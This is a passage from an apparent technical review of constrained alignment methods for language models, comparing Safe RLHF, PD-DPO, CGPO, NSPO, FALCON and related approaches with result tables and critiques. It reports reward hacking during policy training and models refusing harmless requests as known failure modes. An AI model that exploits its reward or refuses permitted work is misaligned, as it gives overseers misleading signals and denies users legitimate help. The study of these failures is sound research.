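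Three runs are too few to establish a trend. Three values in random order would rise steadily one time in six, so the ranking alone can't justify Sahoo and colleagues' claim of p < 0.05. They recommend that others report the error over at least three random seeds, but they don't do so for their own results. They estimated a safe limit for β of 1.08 by fitting a curve with three adjustable parameters to three points. They acknowledge that the fit is exact by construction and that a broader study is needed.

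Their explanation is that a high β makes the policy's responses less varied, which moves them away from the reward models' training data and makes the reward models easier to exploit. The measurements don't support most of this:

- The entropy of the three policies after DPO was nearly identical, at 0.81 to 0.82. During online training, the high-β policy gained a little entropy, although the explanation predicts the largest loss.
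- The high-β policy's responses were closer to the reward models' training data than the low-β policy's, with an average distance of 0.163 compared with 0.175.
- Disagreement between the reward models did rise with β, but it barely changed between the two higher settings, while the hacking measure more than tripled.

The mathematical argument has a similar problem. According to the main text, entropy falls as β rises, but the proof in the appendix leads to the opposite conclusion. The proof also omits a term for the reference policy, so neither conclusion holds in general.

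The paper gives reason to test the assumption that a cautious DPO stage protects later training, but it doesn't disprove it. It also doesn't show that DPO is the cause, because every online run started from a policy already trained with DPO.

### Changing the reward and keeping the optimiser

Another way to test the algorithm's role is to keep GRPO's update and change the form of the reward. Umer and colleagues replaced the single score with comparisons along several learned dimensions of quality. Their reward model, a general preference model, represents a response in each dimension by a pair of numbers. If one response has the pair (a, b) and another has (c, d), the first response's score against the second is bc − ad, and swapping the responses reverses the sign.

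These scores can represent cyclic preferences. If three responses are evenly spaced around a circle, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, which no single ranking can express.

In general preference reinforcement learning (GPRL), the policy writes eight responses. For each dimension, the program averages each response's scores against the other seven. It normalises these averages within each dimension, then weights them and adds them up. Girgis and colleagues also normalised separate reward terms before adding them. A controller tracks each dimension's share of the variation between responses. If the shares drift too far from their starting values, it reduces the weight of the dimensions whose shares have grown and strengthens the KL penalty.

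The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after three passes through the data, with reward models of two sizes. The figures without the controller are calculated from the differences Umer and colleagues report.

| Training | 2B reward model | 8B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension (equivalent to GRPO) | 39.9% | 44.2% |
| Three dimensions, normalised together | 47.1% | 52.3% |
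| Three dimensions, without the controller | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| Three dimensions, full method | 51.1% | 56.5% |

With the larger reward model, going from one dimension to three raised the win rate by 12.3 percentage points. It also activated the controller, which never acts with one dimension because that dimension's share of the variation is always 100%. The controller accounts for 3.7 points of the gain, and normalising the dimensions separately accounts for 4.2. If these effects add up, about 4.5 points remain for the extra dimensions themselves. The controller and separate normalisation both need a reward with several dimensions, so the effects of the algorithm and the form of the reward can't be fully separated.

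Longer training gives more direct evidence about over-optimisation. GRPO with an ordinary reward model improved at first and then declined. GPRL without the controller also declined. After five passes, it was 8.7 points behind the version with the controller, which stayed close to its peak. Adding dimensions raised quality but didn't prevent the decline on its own. Normalising the dimensions together made answers about 30% longer, which suggests that a dimension related to length had gained too much influence.

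These results come from one starting model and one set of preference data, and the AlpacaEval judge was a language model. Umer and colleagues didn't measure violations of any fixed rule. They acknowledge that GPRL can't recover an aspect of quality that the preference model doesn't represent, so a ban missing from the preference data would also be missing from the reward. Even if one dimension represented the ban, gains on the others could outweigh a violation.

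## Training methods that keep the constraint apart from the reward

Other methods give the constraint its own signal to stop gains elsewhere from outweighing a violation. This signal can be a separate set of labels, a judge with a veto or a rule built into text generation. The methods' guarantees differ greatly, and one method protects maths and coding skills instead of limiting violations.

### Safe RLHF

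Dai and colleagues first applied the multiplier approach to language models in 2023 with Safe RLHF. Annotators compare responses once for helpfulness and once for harm. The first set of preferences trains a reward model r, and the second trains a cost model c. PPO then trains the policy on r − λc, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier that is updated during training. If an excellent answer discloses a patient's name, annotators can record its helpfulness and its harm separately instead of combining them in a single preference label.

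Safe RLHF and many of its successors require only the average cost of responses to stay at or below zero. They don't require this of each response because, as Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) note in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, a limit on every possible response is hard to enforce with a neural network.

A limit on this average is looser than a limit on the violation rate, because costs can be negative. In the model that Du and colleagues use, annotators call a response with cost c unsafe with probability σ(c), so half of them would call a response with a cost of zero unsafe. Suppose 80% of a policy's responses have a cost of −2 and 20% have a cost of 8. The average is zero, so the policy meets the constraint, even though nearly every annotator would call a fifth of its responses unsafe. The indicator costs in Constrained GRPO avoid this problem, because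 a very safe response can't offset a violation.

### Primal-dual DPO

Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and a policy. Du and colleagues propose PD-DPO, which uses the same reward and cost preferences but trains only two models, both policies.

The first stage is ordinary DPO on the helpfulness pairs, which produces a policy π_r. The second stage has to bring in the cost, but no annotator has ranked responses by r − λc, so DPO can't fit that combination directly. Du and colleagues instead take the formula for the best policy at a given λ and solve it for the cost:

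c(x, y) = (r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − β log Z(x)) / λ

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two costs gives the probability that annotators call one response more harmful than the other. Z(x) cancels in that difference, as it does in DPO. The difference in reward remains, but the implicit reward of π_r supplies it, so no separate reward model is necessary. With y_s for the safer response and y_h for the more harmful one, the loss on a pair simplifies to

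−log σ((β/λ) × [log(π(y_s) / π_r(y_s)) − log(π(y_h) / π_r(y_h))])

The original reference policy drops out, leaving the ordinary DPO loss on the harm pairs, with the safer response as the preferred one, π_r as the reference and β/λ as the coefficient. Doubling λ doubles the target shift in log-odds for a given cost gap. The second stage also has DPO's weaknesses, including the lack of any direct constraint on responses that appear in no pair.

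The full algorithm repeats the second stage many times. After each round, the policy responds to a sample of prompts, and several annotators mark each response as safe or unsafe. The program converts each response's share of "unsafe" marks into a cost, then uses the average cost to adjust λ, up to a preset ceiling.

Du and colleagues prove that the average cost can exceed zero only by an amount that shrinks with more rounds, more preference pairs and more annotation. The proof assumes that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, that some policy has an average cost strictly below zero (for example, one that refuses harmful questions) and that the two datasets cover the relevant responses well. The bound grows with the square root of the number of possible prompts and responses. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token responses, so the bound shows that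 the method converges but is too loose to be useful for a real model. A variant that collects new preference pairs during training doesn't need the coverage assumption, but its bound still depends on the number of responses.

The experiments differ from the theory. One version keeps λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4, so it enforces no threshold. The other starts from the model trained with λ = 2 and adjusts λ for 20 steps, using an existing cost model in place of annotators. Du and colleagues say that the adaptive version performs much better than the λ = 2 model it started from, but the scores in their appendix are hard to reconcile with that claim. Higher scores are better in both columns.

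| Version | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed λ = 3 | 10.6 | 0.1 |
| Adaptive, threshold 1.4 | 2.5 | −12.3 |
| Adaptive, threshold 1.495 | −3.0 | −10.0 |
| Adaptive, threshold 1.5 | −4.5 | −4.3 |
| Adaptive, threshold 1.6 | −5.6 | 1.7 |

Du and colleagues' chosen threshold of 1.495 gives worse scores on both measures than the fixed λ of 3, though the runs may have used different settings. Moving the threshold from 1.495 to 1.5 changed the helpfulness score by almost six points, so the threshold works like another sensitive setting to tune rather than a limit that a developer could set in advance.

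Du and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained with Safe RLHF also scored better than PD-DPO on the main safety test. PD-DPO's advantage is that it needs less memory, since the fixed version trains on one graphics processor, while Safe RLHF's developers reported using eight.

### A multiplier inside GRPO

Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, derive a version for GRPO, called SAFETY-GRPO, that constrains the distribution of final answers. This suits requirements that no single answer can meet or break, such as a diagnostic model giving positive results at equal rates across demographic groups. But because the constraint depends only on final answers, it does not penalise the model for disclosing a name in its reasoning.

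Their derivation finds the permitted distribution closest to the policy's current answers by multiplying each answer's probability by exp(−λ × cost) and rescaling. If 10% of answers are toxic and the limit is 1%, the odds of a toxic answer must fall by a factor of 11, which requires λ ≈ 2.4. The reward for moving towards this distribution is −λ × cost.

Training alternates between a GRPO update with this reward and a dual step, the usual update to the multiplier. There is no task reward, so the policy is trained only on the constraint and a KL penalty that keeps it near the reference policy.

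With one constraint, GRPO's normalisation cancels the size of the multiplier λ, so any λ well above zero applies the penalty at full strength, and a λ of zero turns it off. The policy would probably overshoot the limit while λ is falling, then drift back once λ reaches zero. Applying the multiplier after normalisation, as Constrained GRPO does, would let the penalty's strength vary with λ again.

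Mohri and colleagues didn't test SAFETY-GRPO. They ran their language model experiments on two related algorithms that reward consistent answers, so how well SAFETY-GRPO limits violations is still unknown.

### Judges with a veto

Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), developed by Meta researchers, does not use a Lagrange multiplier. In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) require a response to satisfy every constraint with probability 1. A language model can't meet this requirement exactly, but the aim is to prevent all violations rather than keep them below a set rate.

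For each prompt, the policy writes several responses, which are checked by a set of judges, some of them short programs and others language models. If any judge finds a violation, the response goes into the negative group, and otherwise it goes into the positive group. A reward model also scores the responses. Training then raises the probability of positive responses with high rewards and, in two of the three versions, lowers the probability of negative responses with low rewards. Training does not raise the probability of a violating response even if it has the highest reward of any response to the prompt, so a violation acts as a veto rather than a penalty that a high reward could outweigh.

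The judges target known faults of each reward model. For maths, they require a correct answer, because the reward model sometimes scores wrong solutions highly. For harmless chat requests, they require a reply, because the reward model can favour refusals. Each type of task has its own prompts, judges, reward model and training settings. Xu and colleagues argue that one set of reward weights can't suit every task, since 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness may work for ordinary requests but lead to risky answers on dangerous ones.

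Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.0 with 70 billion parameters on five kinds of task, including chat, reasoning and safety. They report that CGPO beat PPO by 7.4% on AlpacaEval 2, 12.5% on Arena-Hard (difficult technical questions), 5% on the programming test HumanEval and 2% on IFEval. During training, PPO's scores on two programming tests dropped sharply after a certain number of steps, while CGPO's kept improving. They attribute PPO's drop to reward hacking.

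The comparison can't show how much of this is due to the veto, because CGPO also treats each task separately and uses different optimisers. Its judges also add information that a conventional reward could have included, such as whether a maths answer is correct.

### Updates that spare other abilities

Null-space constrained policy optimisation (NSPO) reverses the usual roles by making safety the reward and using the constraint to protect the model's other abilities. Niu, Xiao and colleagues designed it in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) because the weight changes from safety training often make models worse at maths or programming.

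The method works on each weight matrix W separately:

1. Run the original model on 1,000 examples of general tasks and record the inputs that reach W.
2. Find the directions that these inputs hardly use. Together they approximate the null space of the inputs.
3. During safety training, compute the usual GRPO gradient for W, without the KL penalty.
4. Keep only the part of the gradient that lies in the unused directions.

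Suppose W is a single row of weights, (2, 1), and every recorded input is a multiple of (1, 0). The input (3, 0) gives an output of 6. If the safety gradient would change the row by (0.5, 0.8), the method keeps only (0, 0.8), and the row becomes (2, 1.8). The output for (3, 0) is still 6. An input from a dangerous request, such as (1, 2), now gives 5.6 instead of 4, so the model can respond differently to it.

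In the exact version, the outputs for all recorded inputs stay the same, and a small enough step in the remaining direction never worsens the safety objective. In practice, few directions are completely unused, so Niu and colleagues also keep those that the inputs use very little, which makes the guarantee approximate. The guarantee extends to new tasks only as far as their inputs resemble the recorded ones, and it does not limit the violation rate.

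Two models were trained on 11,000 prompts, with the reward provided by Llama Guard, which classifies content as safe or unsafe. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench measure how often a model gives a harmful response to a harmful request, so lower scores are better. On GSM8K, a maths test, higher scores are better.

| Training | HarmBench, Llama | SORRY-Bench, Llama | GSM8K, Llama | HarmBench, Qwen | SORRY-Bench, Qwen | GSM8K, Qwen |
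|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 34.2% | 75.4% | 13.8% | 41.9% | 81.7% |
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 57.3% | 89.1% | 60.0% | 14.7% | 41.2% | 80.2% |
| DPO on safety labels | 5.7% | 14.8% | 62.6% | 18.3% | 40.9% | 80.7% |
| Safe RLHF | 41.3% | 44.8% | 51.7% | 32.3% | 38.0% | 75.3% |
| NSPO | 0.2% | 16.8% | 76.4% | 0.5% | 19.5% | 82.0% |

NSPO made both models much safer with almost no loss in mathematics. The largest loss on the seven tests of general ability was 2.9 percentage points, for Llama on AlpacaEval. The comparison with plain GRPO is evidence that the projection itself helps. GRPO without a KL penalty was about as safe but lost general ability, and adding the penalty preserved general ability but lost much of the safety. There is still a trade-off, because recording more general examples leaves fewer directions free for safety updates. When Niu and colleagues raised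 the number of examples from 500 to 2,000, general ability improved and safety declined.

Even after training with NSPO, both models gave harmful responses to more than one in seven SORRY-Bench requests. None of the fourteen tests specifically checks whether the models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, and a reward for safety alone does not discourage such refusals.

Safe RLHF made both models considerably worse on HarmBench, although it did well in the comparison by Du and colleagues. This may be because Du and colleagues began with a model that had only had supervised fine-tuning, while Niu and colleagues began with models that already refused most harmful requests. If a policy's average cost is far below the threshold, the multiplier falls to zero, and the helpfulness reward can push the policy towards more violations until the average cost reaches the threshold. But the drop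 in Llama's maths score suggests that the training may also have gone badly in general.

### Making every answer feasible

All the methods so far change probabilities, but none can reduce the probability of a violation to exactly zero. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation*, reduce it to zero by restricting what their system can output. The system, FALCON, uses a language model to solve planning problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities or planning delivery routes on which no van exceeds its capacity. A solution is feasible if it meets every constraint.

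FALCON enforces constraints in two layers. In the first, before the model writes each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a correctly formatted answer and gives all the others a probability of zero. This rules out a missing bracket or a city that doesn't exist, but not an overloaded van.

The second layer is a repair program that turns any well-formed answer into a feasible one. For a tour, it removes repeated cities and inserts missing ones where they add the least distance. For deliveries, it splits overloaded routes. It leaves feasible answers unchanged. This design guarantees 100% feasibility regardless of what the model has learned. Liu and colleagues also bound how much a repair can worsen a solution, and the bound is proportional to how badly the original broke the constraints.

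With feasibility already handled, training can be used to improve quality. The model first learns from solutions by specialised solvers. It then writes several solutions to each problem, and the program discards the infeasible ones. Each pair has the best remaining solution as the preferred response and one of the others as the rejected response. Pairs with a larger difference in quality get more weight. If four feasible tours have lengths of 100, 104, 110 and 116, the three pairs get weights of 0.4, 1 and 1.6.

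The table shows how often solutions were feasible and how much longer they were than a specialised solver's. The versions in the last two rows choose the best of several samples.

| Method | Tours feasible | Extra length | Deliveries feasible | Extra length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 89% | 2.3% | 59% | 6.0% |
| GRPO | 91% | 2.3% | 80% | 8.3% |
| Supervised, with repair | 100% | 2.2% | 100% | 5.7% |
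| FALCON, one sample | 100% | 1.9% | 100% | 5.4% |
| FALCON, several samples | 100% | 0.9% | 100% | 3.5% |
| The same, without repair | 94% | 0.9% | 85% | 3.4% |

With repair, the supervised model's solutions were already always feasible, so preference training improved only the quality of FALCON's final answers. Every preference pair contrasts two feasible solutions, so the pairs contain no direct information about what breaks a constraint. Liu and colleagues still found that this training produced more feasible solutions before repair than GRPO did, by 12 percentage points on one graph problem, so learning to imitate good solutions evidently helped. But without repair the system still broke the constraints on 6% of tours and 15% of deliveries, so feasibility is guaranteed only by the whole system, not by the trained model alone.

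This approach needs a rule that a program can check completely, and a way to fix any violation. A program can block a patient's name if the name is on a list, but it can't block every description that would identify the patient. For ordinary text, the simplest fix is to substitute a refusal for any response that a checker flags. How well this enforces the rule depends on the checker's accuracy.

### A ban, a rate or a preference

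| Method | What it enforces |
|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | An average cost, as a learned cost model measures it |
| PD-DPO with an adaptive λ | An average cost, in theory |
| PD-DPO with a fixed λ | A preference for safer responses |
| SAFETY-GRPO | An average cost of final answers, untested |
| CGPO | A preference that no reward can outbid, among the responses it samples and judges |
| NSPO | A preference for safe responses, with protection for other abilities |
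| FALCON | A ban on whatever its programs can check and repair |

If violations earn reward, the best policy under a 1% threshold commits violations in the full 1% of responses, because committing fewer would earn less reward. For an assistant that answers a million requests a day, this means 10,000 violations daily, and the multiplier does not push the rate any lower. A much lower threshold is useful only if the program can measure such a low rate. To be 95% confident that violations occur in fewer than one in a million responses, someone has to check about three million responses and find no violations.

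None of these methods corrects a violation that its check misses. Safe RLHF and SAFETY-GRPO give the violation no penalty, however large λ becomes. CGPO puts the response in the positive group and reinforces it if its reward is high. In NSPO, Llama Guard classifies the response as safe, and FALCON's repair program would leave it unchanged. Separating the constraint from the reward prevents the reward from outweighing it, but finding missed violations requires a better check, such as the audits that Moya and colleagues used.

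### When a gate starves training

CGPO's veto and trust-anchored gating both give a response credit only if it meets a condition. This works well when the policy meets the condition fairly often but not always, because a group then contains both compliant and non-compliant responses, and training reinforces only the compliant ones.

If compliant responses are rare, training has few examples to reinforce. A policy that complies 1% of the time needs 100 attempts on average to produce one compliant response, and 459 attempts for a 99% chance of at least one. The version of CGPO that learns only from positive responses learns nothing from a group without any. Neither does the version based on DPO, which needs a compliant response to pair with a violating one. Only the policy-gradient version can still make the sampled violations less likely, but other violations may become more likely as a result.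 The all-or-nothing driving reward described earlier had the same shortage of training signal.

Adding judges makes this worse. If a response has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent judges, it has only an 11% chance of passing all ten. And if each judge wrongly rejects 2% of good responses, together they reject about 18% of them.

A multiplier works better at this stage if the costs are graded, because serious violations are still penalised more than minor ones. The other solution is to teach compliance by example before applying the gate, as FALCON does. Its preference training needs at least two feasible solutions to a problem to form a pair. After supervised training, 59% of the model's delivery routes were feasible, so if attempts are independent, about 99% of groups of eight contain a usable pair. GPT-4o, which had no such training, produced feasible routes 15% of the time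 on the same problems. At that rate, only about a third of groups would contain a usable pair.
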